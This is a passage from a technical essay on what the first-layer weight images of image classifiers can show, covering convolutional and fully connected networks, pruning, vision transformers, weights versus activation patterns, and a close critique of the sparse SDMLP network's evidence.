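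The energy profile stays the same if we replace the filters with certain mixtures of one another (mathematically, if we rotate the set), so a bank of Gabor filters and a bank of unreadable mixtures can have identical profiles. The result about energy profiles therefore explains which frequencies the layer as a whole responds to, but not why single filters so often look like clean stripes.

The task can still affect the first-layer filters. *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network trained to tell natural colour photographs from artificially coloured ones. Nearly all its first-layer filters are sensitive to colour, and they have no apparent orientation. This need not contradict the random-label result, because the formula assumes that the labels don't depend on the statistics of small patches, and in this task they probably do.

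### Small fully connected networks

Weight images from ordinary MNIST classifiers are much less tidy. In a small network, some show part of a stroke or a localized patch of ink, with weights of the opposite sign beside it. Others look like scattered pixels, and a single image often contains both a stroke and areas of speckle where training barely changed the starting weights. Bricken and colleagues' conventionally trained baseline on CIFAR-10 pixels also had speckled weights.

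A network can classify digits well long before its weights look smooth. scikit-learn's example stops training after eight passes through about 21,000 digits, when the network correctly classifies 98.6% of the training digits and 95.3% of the test digits. Rough-looking weights may therefore only mean that training stopped before they had smoothed out.

Regularisation also affects how the weights look. It usually adds a penalty on large weights, which pulls every weight towards zero at each training step. Weights that the data keep reinforcing remain, while random speckle on unused pixels slowly fades. In the example, the speckle fades little because the penalty is weak and the training short. According to scikit-learn, very large weights may mean that regularisation is too weak or the learning rate too high.

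The choice of training algorithm can also change how much noise is left in the weight images, even between networks with similar accuracy. In the slides *what do neural network weights reliably learn?*, Singh splits each trained first-layer weight vector into its random starting values and a part built from the training images. The more the weights grow, the more the part built from images dominates. They grow especially under Adam, which in effect raises the first layer's learning rate more than that of other layers. Raising only that layer's learning rate under plain gradient descent gave qualitatively the same result.

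Singh's figures also suggest that the first layer matters more in a small network than in the deep ones that Chowers and Weiss froze. A linear classifier, with no hidden layer, reached 92% on MNIST. A network with two layers of weights reached 96% when only its first layer was trained and 90% when only its last layer was, so random first-layer weights did worse than no hidden layer. The MNIST weights can therefore look partly random and still be needed for accuracy.

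### Pruned networks

Pruning produces weight sparsity by removing a network's least important weights, usually the smallest. It can make the whole computation small enough to draw. For example, an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons has 26,432 weights, 25,088 of which connect pixels to the first layer. Pruning and retraining can cut the total to 539, and the network still classifies 90.5% of test digits correctly, down from a little over 95%.

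A diagram with a line for every weight left after pruning is still hard to read. One image of each first-layer neuron's incoming weights can replace all the lines into that neuron. The first layer then takes at most 32 images, and only the connections after it need lines. Some of the images show clear shapes, while others look like random pixels even after pruning.

The first layer doesn't have to be pruned, because a weight image takes up the same space however many weights it contains. If only the later layers are pruned, the network keeps 95% of its original weights, its accuracy is 93.5%, and the diagram is simpler. The weight images are harder to name than in the fully pruned version, but the effect of each neuron's output is much easier to follow. For example, light in the middle of the image counts strongly against a 0, which normally has a hole there. The score for 2 is constant,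 so the network outputs "2" whenever the other scores are low enough. None of its weight images is a picture of a 2, and a viewer who looked for one would misunderstand how the network recognises that digit.

The method works poorly for convolutional networks because a filter with only one surviving weight applies that weight at every position, and each application needs its own line in the diagram. In one heavily pruned network with three convolutional layers and 80% accuracy, the diagram for the digit 7's score alone had 1,659 nodes.

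### Large fully connected networks

A fully connected network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffled the pixels of every training image in the same way, the network would learn just as well, and its weight images would be shuffled to match. Any local pattern in the weight images must therefore come from the training data.

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) found that the first-layer weight images of large fully connected networks gained structure and became more localised as the training set grew. They trained the networks on up to about 12 million photographs from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 11,000 classes. They reduced each photograph to 64 × 64 pixels, which gives a first-layer neuron 12,288 weights. They don't describe the weight images as oriented, so this is evidence for local filters but not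 for Gabor filters.

The networks in that comparison were also trained on altered copies of the photographs (flipped, cropped or blended with one another), a practice called data augmentation. Without it, a network trained on the full set of photographs still had largely structureless weights. After further training on CIFAR-10, a network with six blocks of layers reached 91.5% accuracy with augmentation in the first stage of training and 69.9% without. Cropping may help to produce local weights because it shifts the same object to slightly different positions, which makes neighbouring pixels more interchangeable.

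Bachmann and colleagues' pictures of the weights hide part of the pattern. For each pixel, they show only the largest of the red, green and blue weights, so colour is lost and a negative value appears only if all three weights are negative. If the signs were random and independent, that would happen at one pixel in eight. The pictures show fairly well where a neuron's weights are concentrated, but they are a poor guide to the balance of excitation and inhibition.

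### Vision transformers

Many current vision models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. This first step is a convolution whose filters move one whole patch at a time, so its weights can be drawn like AlexNet's. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, each filter has 768 weights.

Single filters are harder to interpret here because no activation function directly follows them. Later layers work with mixtures of the filters' outputs, so a different set of filters, each a blend of the old ones, could support nearly the same computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer, showed the filters' principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation among them, rather than single filters. Rotating the set of filters leaves these components unchanged. The components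 resembled plausible building blocks for the fine detail within a patch, but each one summarises the whole layer and may not look like any single filter in it.

### What the comparison can't settle

Readable first layers are common in convolutional networks, with exceptions such as the 2026 ResNet-34, and much rarer in small fully connected ones. The two groups differ in too many ways for pictures of the weights alone to explain the contrast. Training must pick out the relevant pixels for a fully connected neuron from the whole image, and it provides far fewer examples than for a convolutional filter. In a 224 × 224 photograph, an InceptionV1 filter moves two pixels at a time and covers about 12,500 patches, while a fully connected neuron gets one example per image. The well-known convolutional networks were also trained on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied than MNIST. Separating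 these causes, or measuring what sparse activation adds to them, requires either a mathematical account of how weights change in training or experiments that change one factor at a time.

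## What the mathematics allows a weight image to show

A simple argument supports reading a neuron's weights as a picture of what it responds to. Leaving out the bias, we can write the weighted sum as

w · x = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. Among images of equal length, the sum is largest when θ is zero, so the image that drives the neuron hardest is a multiple of w. The weight image is therefore the neuron's ideal stimulus. ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh never decrease as the sum grows, so with these activation functions no image of the same length gives a larger output.

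The ideal stimulus changes when individual pixel values are limited. If the only limit is that every pixel must lie between 0 and 1, the best image is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative, regardless of the weight's size. If pixels can't be negative and the image has a fixed length, as with SDMLP's normalised photographs, the best image has pixel values proportional to the weights where they are positive and is black everywhere else.

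Real images that strongly activate a neuron may also look nothing like the ideal one. The weighted sum of a neuron with 784 weights depends on only one direction in its input, and changes in the other 783 don't affect it. For example, the weights (1, −1) give the images (0.6, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.4) the same sum, 0.5. An image with a cosine similarity (cos θ) of 0.2 to the weights may be among a neuron's strongest inputs, even though 96% of its squared length lies in directions that have no effect on the sum.

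### Weights as a filter

The main objection to reading weights as pictures comes from brain imaging, where researchers often train linear classifiers on recordings and draw maps of the weights. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from an activation pattern, which shows where in the data the signal appears. A neuron's weights are a filter, so they may have to cancel interference as well as pick up the signal.

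Two pixels are enough to show the difference. Suppose an object affects only the first pixel, while changes in the lighting affect both:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal from the object and d is the distracting light. They are independent, and each has variance 1. The weights (1, −1) give x₁ − x₂ = s, which recovers the object's signal exactly. The second pixel has a weight of the same magnitude as the first, although it contains no signal from the object.

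Haufe and colleagues' formula for the activation pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, a table with each pixel's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. In the example, its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by w gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), and wᵀΣw, the variance of the weighted sum, is 1. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first pixel. In general, each entry of a is the covariance between a pixel and the neuron's sum, divided by the variance of the sum.

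The weights (1, −1) still describe the neuron correctly, since brightening only the second pixel lowers the sum. The pattern shows how the pixels tend to differ between images that give the neuron a high sum and images that give it a low one. The weights and the pattern can also differ in the opposite way. A neuron with weights (1, 0) on the same data has the pattern (1, 0.5), so the second pixel tends to be bright when the sum is high, even though it doesn't affect the sum.

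A positive weight does not guarantee a signal either. In another two-channel example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, although the second is almost uncorrelated with the class.

They then simulated 100 data sets on an 8 × 8 grid, with a signal in two corners and a stronger distractor in one of those corners and in a third corner. All the classifiers they trained put large weights in the third corner, where there was no signal. The correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44 without regularisation, 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. For the activation patterns, it was 0.96 to 0.99. Weight sparsity made the maps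 simpler but didn't remove the large weights in the third corner.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the interference. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, added artificial signals of varying strength to recordings from 38 electrodes in a patient's brain. Some electrodes without the added signal ranked high in the classifiers' weights when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong. They caution that it is hard to know which case applies to a real problem.

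In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so multiplying by Σ blurs the weights. The coarse and fine patterns in the earlier table had strengths λ of 1 and 0.01. The variance of a pattern is λ², so Σ multiplies the coarse part of the weights by 1 and the fine part by 0.0001. A weight image covered in speckle can therefore have a smooth activation pattern, because photographs contain so little fine detail that the speckle hardly affects the neuron's sum.

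However, a smooth pattern may reveal little about the network. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the example of linear discriminant analysis, a standard two-class method with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average images of the two classes. The paper shows that multiplying these weights by Σ gives an activation pattern of μ₊ − μ₋. Anyone could compute that difference without training a classifier. Only the weights show how the classifier tells the classes apart, since the pattern is just the average difference between them.

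### Whitened data

If the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the weights and the activation pattern have the same shape. For other data, they match only if w is an eigenvector of Σ, a pattern that Σ rescales without changing its shape. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the pixels of any data set uncorrelated and equal in variance, so the weights of a neuron trained on whitened images are also its activation pattern.

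But each whitened pixel is a mixture of the original ones. In the two-pixel example, the most symmetric whitening gives (2s + d)/√5 and (−s + 2d)/√5. The weights that recover s from these are (2, −1)/√5, or about (0.89, −0.45). These weights correctly show that both whitened pixels contain some of the signal, but they would still mislead a viewer who mistook the second whitened pixel for the second original pixel.

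Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues tested the idea in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), using 8 × 8 images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks against a background of smoothed noise. They compared five whitening and related methods, using 16 techniques that score how much each pixel matters to a classifier. The best three methods brought the average accuracy of the scores close to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds, though the improvement varied between techniques and classifiers. In a two-variable analysis like the example above, four of the five methods left some weight on the uninformative variable. The fifth removed it by subtracting from each variable the part predictable from the other, but Clark and colleagues note that this wouldn't work in general with more variables.

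### The average image that activates a neuron

A natural check on a weight image is to average the images that activate the neuron. For Gaussian inputs with mean image μ, the average of all images that give the neuron a sum of z is

μ + a(z − z̄)

where z̄ is the neuron's mean sum. If we now average over every image that activates the neuron, the result still differs from μ only by a multiple of a, which points along Σw. Suppose s and d in the two-pixel example are Gaussian with a mean of zero. A ReLU neuron with weights (1, −1) and no bias is active when s is positive, and its average activating image is (0.80, 0). The check would seem to contradict the weights even though both are correct.

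With white noise as the input, Σ is a multiple of the identity, and the average differs from the mean along w itself. This is why physiologists can recover the weights of a linear cell from its responses to white noise. Photographs aren't Gaussian, so their average can also differ from the mean in other directions. Under Top-K, even Gaussian inputs don't guarantee the simple result, because the other neurons' weights also affect which images activate the neuron.

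### Activation patterns in a ReLU network

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, extended activation patterns to deep networks with a method called PatternNet. They point out that ReLU hides everything below zero, so a neuron's weights need to cancel only the distractors that occur in images that activate it. PatternNet therefore estimates one pattern for the images that activate a neuron and another for the rest. The first is proportional to

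E₊[xz] − E₊[x] E[z]

where E₊ is an average over the images with a positive sum and E is an average over all images.

Kindermans and colleagues tested an estimated pattern by using it to subtract the neuron's signal from the input, then measuring how well the best weighted sum of the remainder could predict the neuron's value. In VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using the weights as the pattern removed some of the information about the neuron's value in the first layer, but did little better than using random directions in higher layers. VGG-16's weights are therefore closer to patterns in the first layer than in its other layers, but the estimated patterns removed much more of the information overall. The first-layer filters cover only 3 × 3 pixels, so this result may not hold for neurons that cover a whole image.

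*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the distinction to sparse autoencoders. The encoder weights compute a neuron's activity and act as a filter. The decoder weights write that activity into the reconstruction and act as a pattern. A classifier has no decoder, so its activation patterns have to be estimated from data.

### What gradient descent writes into the weights

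Weights also carry traces of how training produced them. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights after each image by

−η δ x

where η is the learning rate and δ is the rate at which the error grows as the neuron's sum z grows. For one image, δ is a single number, so the change is a brighter, dimmer or negative copy of that image. Training on batches adds up several such copies. After any number of steps, the weights of a first-layer neuron are

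w = w₀ + c₁x⁽¹⁾ + c₂x⁽²⁾ + … + c_N x⁽ᴺ⁾

where w₀ holds the random starting values, x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᴺ⁾ are the training images, and each coefficient c adds up all the changes that one image caused. This is the split into starting values and training images that Singh used to study MNIST networks.

In a classifier with one hidden layer and the usual training loss, an image's contribution at one step has the coefficient

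η f′(z) × [v₁(y₁ − p₁) + v₂(y₂ − p₂) + …]

Here f′(z) is the slope of the activation function, v₁ is the neuron's outgoing weight to class 1, p₁ is the probability the network gives that class, and y₁ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 if not. Suppose an active ReLU neuron has a single outgoing weight of 1, to "frog". If the network gives a frog image a 30% probability of being a frog, the image is added to the neuron's weights with a coefficient of 0.7η. If it gives a deer image a 20% probability of being a frog, the image is subtracted with a coefficient of 0.2η. An image that leaves the neuron inactive adds nothing, because f′(z) is zero. An image that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty adds almost nothing.

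Training cannot change the weights in any direction that is missing from the training images. If a corner pixel of MNIST is 0 in every image, its weight keeps its random starting value throughout training. If the background is −1 instead, the weights of all the pixels that are always background change by the same amount, so that region of the weight image keeps its random starting speckle but becomes uniformly lighter or darker.

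Training changes the weights slowly along patterns that are weak in the images. For a single linear neuron with a squared-error loss, the fraction of the initial noise left along a pattern of strength λ after t steps is (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, after 1,000 steps almost none is left for λ = 1, 0.7% for λ = 0.1, and 95% for λ = 0.01. The remaining noise is therefore mostly fine speckle, which is easy to see but has little effect on the neuron's sum.

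Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, gradually removes even the noise on pixels that are always black. If it shrinks every weight by 0.01% at each step, about 37% of that noise is left after 10,000 steps. It also shrinks the contributions of earlier images, so recent ones count for more.

The sum-of-images formula does not hold under Adam, because Adam scales each weight's change by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. In the first step, every weight with a non-zero gradient changes by about the same amount, so the weight for a pixel of brightness 0.01 changes about as much as the weight for one of brightness 0.9. The first change is therefore a flat silhouette rather than a copy of the image. Pixels that are rarely or only faintly lit can get much larger weights under Adam than under plain gradient descent.

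### Why a sum of many images looks like noise

Even without leftover starting noise, a sum of recognisable images usually isn't recognisable. Suppose the weights are the sum of 1,000 equally strong, mutually orthogonal images. The cosine similarity between the sum and any one of the images is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, which is far too low for a viewer to notice that image in the sum.

Images of one class have something in common, and this shared part can survive if the coefficients have the same sign. Over 1,000 images with equal positive coefficients, the shared part grows 1,000-fold while the unrelated differences grow only about 32-fold, so the result is a blurred average. If half the coefficients are negative, the shared part cancels and only the differences remain.

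A sum of photographs with random signs looks like soft clouds rather than speckle, because it has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the photographs. Fine speckle can come from the noise in the initial weights. It can also arise because the photographs' coefficients don't stay random, since training first corrects the errors that coarse patterns can fix. Later contributions then tend to cancel in the coarse patterns and build up in the fine ones, which is the drift towards whitening that Chowers and Weiss described.

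### How Top-K could make weights clearer

Under plain Top-K, only the k neurons with the highest weighted sums pass them on, so only those neurons' weights change in response to an image. (If the rule also subtracts the next-highest weighted sum, the weights of the neuron that produced it change too, unless training treats the subtracted value as a constant.) With 10,000 neurons, k = 10 and the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, the average neuron is in the top k for 50 photographs. A ReLU neuron that is active for half of the training photographs has 25,000 in the sum of photographs that forms its we
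ight image. For unrelated images of equal strength, the similarity between this sum and each image in it would be about 0.14 for the Top-K neuron and 0.006 for the ReLU neuron.

Activating on fewer images doesn't necessarily make a neuron's weights look like a clear picture. The neurons that win the competition for an image can change during training, so a neuron's weights may contain images that no longer activate it. A strongly negative bias could also restrict a ReLU neuron to 50 photographs without any competition, but competition can add a reason for those photographs to resemble each other.

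When all inputs and weight vectors have length one and there are no biases, each neuron's weighted sum is cos θ, the cosine similarity between its weights and the image. The neurons with the highest similarity win, and no neuron can win by having longer weights. If a winner's weights move towards the image, the neuron becomes more likely to win for similar images and less likely to win for different ones.

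With k = 1 and no labels, the process becomes spherical k-means, a standard method for dividing data into clusters. It repeats two steps:

1. Assign each image to the neuron whose weights have the highest cosine similarity to it.
2. Replace each neuron's weights with the sum of its assigned images, scaled to length one.

The second step follows from the argument about the ideal stimulus, with the roles of weights and image reversed. A neuron's total similarity to its images is w · (x⁽¹⁾ + x⁽²⁾ + …), which is largest when w points in the same direction as the sum. For example, a neuron that wins the two-pixel images (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) ends up with weights proportional to (1.8, 0.6), or (0.95, 0.32) when scaled to unit length. Neither step can lower the total similarity over all images, so the process settles, though not always on the best possible clusters.

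Every coefficient in this sum is positive, so nothing cancels, and non-negative pixels produce non-negative weights. The weight image is also, by construction, proportional to the average of the images that activate the neuron, whereas in an ordinary network the two can differ greatly. The result is a prototype, which is sharp if a few similar images activate the neuron and blurred if many different ones do.

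In a supervised classifier, a neuron's weights need not be an average of the images it wins. If a neuron with an outgoing weight to "frog" wins a deer photograph, training subtracts the deer from its weights. Images that the network already classifies confidently have little effect, so difficult images shape the weights more than typical ones do. When k is above 1, the error also depends on what the other winners contribute. If the weights can't be negative, training stops any subtraction at zero, which keeps negative areas out of the weight image but doesn't make it an average.

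The k-means account could still hold approximately for a classifier if each neuron is active mostly on images from classes that its outgoing weights support, because most of the neuron's coefficients would then be positive. SDMLP was trained with labels, and its recognisable weight images are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show which part of its design produced them.

### Why a neuron's own weights no longer settle when it fires

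*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls ReLU an absolute activation rule and Top-K a relative one. A ReLU neuron is active for all inputs on one side of a flat boundary, which its weights and bias determine completely. When neurons compete to be active, as they do under Top-K, the boundary also depends on the other neurons' weights. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, not image classifiers, but this part of its analysis depends only on the activation rule.

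Suppose k = 1, neuron A has weights (1, 0) and neuron B has weights (0.8, 0.6). An image (0.90, 0.44) gives A a sum of 0.90 and B a sum of about 0.98, so A is inactive. If we deleted B, A would fire for the same image. Which of the two fires depends on the difference between their weights, (0.2, −0.6). Light on the second pixel therefore counts heavily against A, although A's weight image shows no influence there.

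With more than one winner, the set of inputs that activate a neuron can have a shape too complicated for a single weight image to show. If k = 2 and there are three neurons, A, B and C, then A is active wherever it beats B or C, and these two regions together can have an inward corner. Zhang and colleagues note that a Top-K neuron's active region can also consist of several separate pieces.

The ideal-stimulus argument holds if all the weight vectors have length one. An image proportional to A's weights has a cosine similarity of 1 to A and less than 1 to any neuron with different weights, so A always wins. Without normalisation, A can lose even on this image. A neuron with a weight vector twice as long as A's and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to A would have a sum of 1.6 against A's 1.

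### Why some weights become local

Prototypes cover a whole object, but many first-layer neurons respond to one small area. Chowers and Weiss's energy profile doesn't determine whether a neuron will do this, and the formula behind it uses only the covariances between pixels. More recent theories use properties of images that covariances don't capture, such as sharp edges.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons to distinguish artificial 28 × 28 images whose brightness varied over short distances from those whose brightness varied over longer ones. The network classified over 98% of the images correctly. About half its neurons developed weights concentrated in one small region, and the rest developed wave-like weights across the whole image. When Ingrosso and Goldt replaced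 the images with Gaussian images with the same covariances but no sharp edges, the local weights disappeared and all the neurons learned mixtures of waves.

They measured concentration with the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + … + w_D⁴) / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_D²)²

It is 1 if only one weight is non-zero and 1/D if all D weights have the same magnitude. For 784 weights, 1/D is about 0.001.

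For a simplified single neuron, the average change in the weights during training has two parts:

dw/dt = αCw + βT(w, w, w)

C contains the covariances between pairs of pixels. T, the fourth-order cumulant, measures the structure in groups of four pixels that the covariances don't account for, and it is zero for Gaussian images. α and β depend on the activation function and the labels, and α also depends on the current weights. If the statistics are the same at every position, the eigenvectors of C are waves that cover the whole image, and C does not single out any location. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the T term from their calculation, the weights never became local.

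Non-Gaussian images don't always produce local weights. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, analysed a single ReLU neuron on similar data and found that the result depends on how brightness values are distributed at each pixel. If the values cluster near two extremes, like black and white, strong groups of neighbouring weights grow disproportionately fast and the weights become local. If most values are moderate and a few are extreme, the weights spread out as waves. The theory predicted the exact position of the strongest weight in 26 of 28 simulations. It also correctly predicted waves for a class of strongly non-Gaussian data whose contours of equal probability are ellipses.

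None of these networks used Top-K or a penalty that favours sparse activity, so localised weights in a Top-K network are not by themselves evidence that sparse activation produced them. The theories also leave much of real first layers unexplained. Lufkin and colleagues' neurons don't develop a preferred orientation, the defining property of a Gabor filter. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledged that ordinary image classification hadn't produced convolution-like structure in fully connected networks. A year later, Bachmann and colleagues found localised weights in such networks after training on millions of augmented photographs.

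Non-Gaussian structure seems to matter in convolutional networks too. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) tracked the excess kurtosis of the filters' weighted sums while AlexNet and two other networks trained on ImageNet. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution and positive when extreme values are unusually common. It rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, just as AlexNet's Gabor filters formed. Independent component analysis, which selects the least Gaussian weighted sums, produced similar filters from the same photographs. Principal component analysis uses only covariances, and it produced waves instead.

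The timing doesn't prove that non-Gaussian sums cause the filters to form. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, the excess kurtosis of the sums fell as the weights became local. Lufkin and colleagues produced waves from data for which the excess kurtosis was infinite.

The training objective also affects the weights. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) studies networks that learn without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image and different outputs for different images. The simple convolutional network in the paper averages each filter's response over all positions. Torralba and Weiss prove that, for a wide range of alterations, the best first-layer filters are waves with no preferred location if the images have the same statistics at every position. Networks trained on real photographs also learned such waves, even though photographs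 contain the sharp edges that theories of local weights rely on.

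## Experiments that change the activation function of a classifier

One could test whether sparse activity makes first-layer weights readable by training two classifiers that differ only in their activation function and drawing the weights of both. Two studies come close to this experiment. Bricken and colleagues trained the SDMLP and a ReLU network on the same photographs and drew the weights of neurons from each. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, compared digit classifiers with increasingly steep activation functions. In both studies, whole animals or digits appeared in the weights when a few neurons dominated the response to each image. But both studies also changed other parts of the network or its training along with the activation function.

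### How the SDMLP learns

Readable weights were a by-product of the SDMLP. Bricken and colleagues designed it for continual learning, in which a network learns a few classes at a time and must not forget earlier ones. An ordinary network overwrites old weights as it trains on new classes. If only a few neurons are active for each image, training changes only those neurons' weights.

The design comes from Sparse Distributed Memory, Pentti Kanerva's 1988 model of how brains might store patterns. Each neuron in the model has an address, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a storage vector, which it adds to the output when it is active. The SDMLP uses a neuron's incoming weights as its address and its outgoing weights to the classes as its storage vector. Kanerva's addresses were random and fixed, but the SDMLP learns its addresses, which are the weights shown in the pictures.

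One training step works as follows:

1. Divide the image by its length.
2. Compute each neuron's weighted sum, without a bias.
3. Subtract the (k+1)th largest sum from all the sums and set negative results to zero, which leaves at most k neurons active.
4. Multiply each active neuron's outgoing weights by its output and add them up to get the class scores, again without a bias.
5. Change the weights of both layers by gradient descent.
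6. Set every negative weight in either layer to zero.
7. Divide each neuron's incoming weights by their length.

Because step 6 includes the outgoing weights, an SDMLP neuron can raise a class score but never lower one. It can make "deer" less probable only by raising the score of another class.

Training starts with every neuron active, and the number of active neurons, k, then falls by the same amount after each pass through the data. With 1,000 neurons, a target of k = 10 and a schedule of 100 passes, k is 505 after 50 passes. On CIFAR-10 pixels, k reached its target after about 200 passes.

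Bricken and colleagues' main results come from plain gradient descent, without the running averages of past gradients that optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp use. These averages become outdated when a neuron is inactive for many steps. Adam keeps changing the inactive neuron's weights in an old direction, and both Adam and RMSProp can make far too large a change when the neuron becomes active again. In a test with a single weight, Adam's step reached about 5 times the true gradient and RMSProp's about 50 times. Under Top-K, these optimizers can therefore change a neuron's weights in ways that have little to do with the images that currently activate it.

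### Nine neurons from each network

Bricken and colleagues trained both networks directly on CIFAR-10 pixels and plotted the weights of nine randomly chosen neurons from each. A bird, a frog and several deer and horses are visible in the SDMLP's weights, while the ReLU network's weights look like noise. They conclude that SDMLP neurons specialise in a class, and sometimes in particular examples within it.

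With the study's default settings of 1,000 neurons and k = 10, the average neuron is active for 500 of the 50,000 training photographs. If a neuron's weights were the sum of 500 unrelated photographs of equal strength, they would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 to each photograph, and no single animal would stand out. So if a deer is clearly visible in the weights, either the photographs that shaped the neuron resemble one another or a few of them account for most of its weights.

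Bricken and colleagues looked more closely at one neuron with a frog-like weight image. They describe its weights as a superposition of similar frog images, and the three training photographs that most activated it resembled the frog. They also used UMAP, a method that reduces each image's 3,072 numbers to a position on a flat map, to find the three photographs nearest to the neuron's weights. One of these was a horse, which they attributed to the map's imprecision.

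The match with the three frogs is weaker evidence than it seems. An SDMLP neuron's weighted sum is the cosine similarity between its weights and the image, so the photographs with the highest sums are by definition the ones most similar to the weights. Subtracting the (k+1)th sum can change the order of the activations a little. The hundreds of photographs that activate the neuron less strongly would be a better test, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they look like frogs.

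The frog image also can't show where the neuron stops being active. Pixels and weights are non-negative, so almost every neuron has a positive sum for every photograph. About 990 of the 1,000 neurons are inactive only because others rank higher, an effect that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* calls rank interference. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), a study of sparse autoencoders, shows that the inputs that activate a particular set of k neurons out of N lie inside k(N − k) flat boundaries, one for each pairing of an active neuron with an inactive one. For k = 10 and N = 1,000, there are 9,900 boundaries, and the frog neuron's weights help determine only 990 of them.

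### The class entropies come from other networks

Bricken and colleagues also measured how selective the neurons were. They passed all the CIFAR-10 training data through each network and counted how often each neuron was active for each class. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the shares of a neuron's activations that come from the ten classes, its class entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₀ ln p₁₀)

A neuron that is active for only one class has an entropy of 0. If it is active equally often for two classes, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and for all ten it is ln 10, or 2.30. The table gives the average entropy for each network, with more weight on neurons that are active more often. The third column converts this average into the number of equally frequent classes that would give the same entropy.

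| Network | Mean class entropy | Equivalent number of classes | Accuracy after learning classes in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDMLP | 0.99 | 2.7 | 54% |
| SDMLP, Top-K survivors unchanged | 1.36 | 3.9 | 35% |
| Plain Top-K | 1.48 | 4.4 | 29% |
| SDMLP without L2 normalisation | 1.96 | 7.1 | 20% |
| ReLU | 2.25 | 9.5 | 21% |

The accuracies in the table show that these entropies come from networks trained on embeddings, the 256 numbers that another network computes from each photograph. The 54% equals the result for an SDMLP that received embeddings and trained with momentum, as the networks in the entropy measurement did. The 29% for plain Top-K also matches the experiments on embeddings. With raw pixels, the SDMLP's best accuracy was 42% when it learned the classes in sequence, and even networks trained on all ten classes at once reached only 53%. Weights trained on embeddings have no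 positions in an image and can't be drawn as pictures, so 0.99 and 2.25 are not the entropies of the animal and noise pictures.

The measure is also biased towards sparse networks, because it records only whether a neuron is active, not how strongly. Suppose a ReLU neuron outputs 0.9 for every frog and 0.01 for every other image. It is highly selective in practice, but it is active for all images, so its entropy is the maximum of 2.30. Bricken and colleagues found that almost every input activated every ReLU neuron, which raises the average entropy towards the maximum even if the neurons respond much more strongly to some classes than to others. The four Top-K networks are easier to compare with one another, since the same number of neurons can be active in each.

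### Separating the causes

The SDMLP differs from the ReLU network in more than Top-K. It has no negative weights or biases, and its weight vectors and input images have length one. Bricken and colleagues published weight images only for the full SDMLP and the ordinary ReLU network, not for the versions in between, so the weight images can't show how much of the difference comes from Top-K.

The entropies of some intermediate versions suggest that the components interact. Replacing ReLU with plain Top-K lowers the entropy from 2.25 to 1.48, and adding the other changes lowers it further to 0.99. But removing only the normalisation from the SDMLP raises it to 1.96, which is higher than for plain Top-K, although plain Top-K has no normalisation either. Without normalisation, 13 neurons with very large weights won the competition for many images from all classes. So normalisation seems to matter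 a lot alongside the other SDMLP rules, and its effect can't simply be added to theirs.

Non-negative weights could also make the pictures clearer, even without sparse activity. A neuron with no negative weights can't cancel distracting light by subtracting one pixel from another, so its weights are less likely to contain patterns unrelated to the object. Allowing negative weights did little harm to continual learning. Accuracy on embeddings fell from 63% to 57%, whereas it fell to 20% when Bricken and colleagues removed the normalisation or added a bias to the hidden layer. However, these figures measure forgetting, so non-negative weights might still matter a great deal for the pictures.

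A control network that replaces the SDMLP's Top-K with ReLU and keeps its other rules would be of limited use. With non-negative pixels and weights and no biases, the sums are never negative, so ReLU changes nothing and the whole network becomes linear. A more informative experiment would start from the ordinary ReLU network, replace ReLU with Top-K, train on pixels and draw the weights, then add the other rules one at a time. Bricken and colleagues have published their code, so the experiment is feasible.

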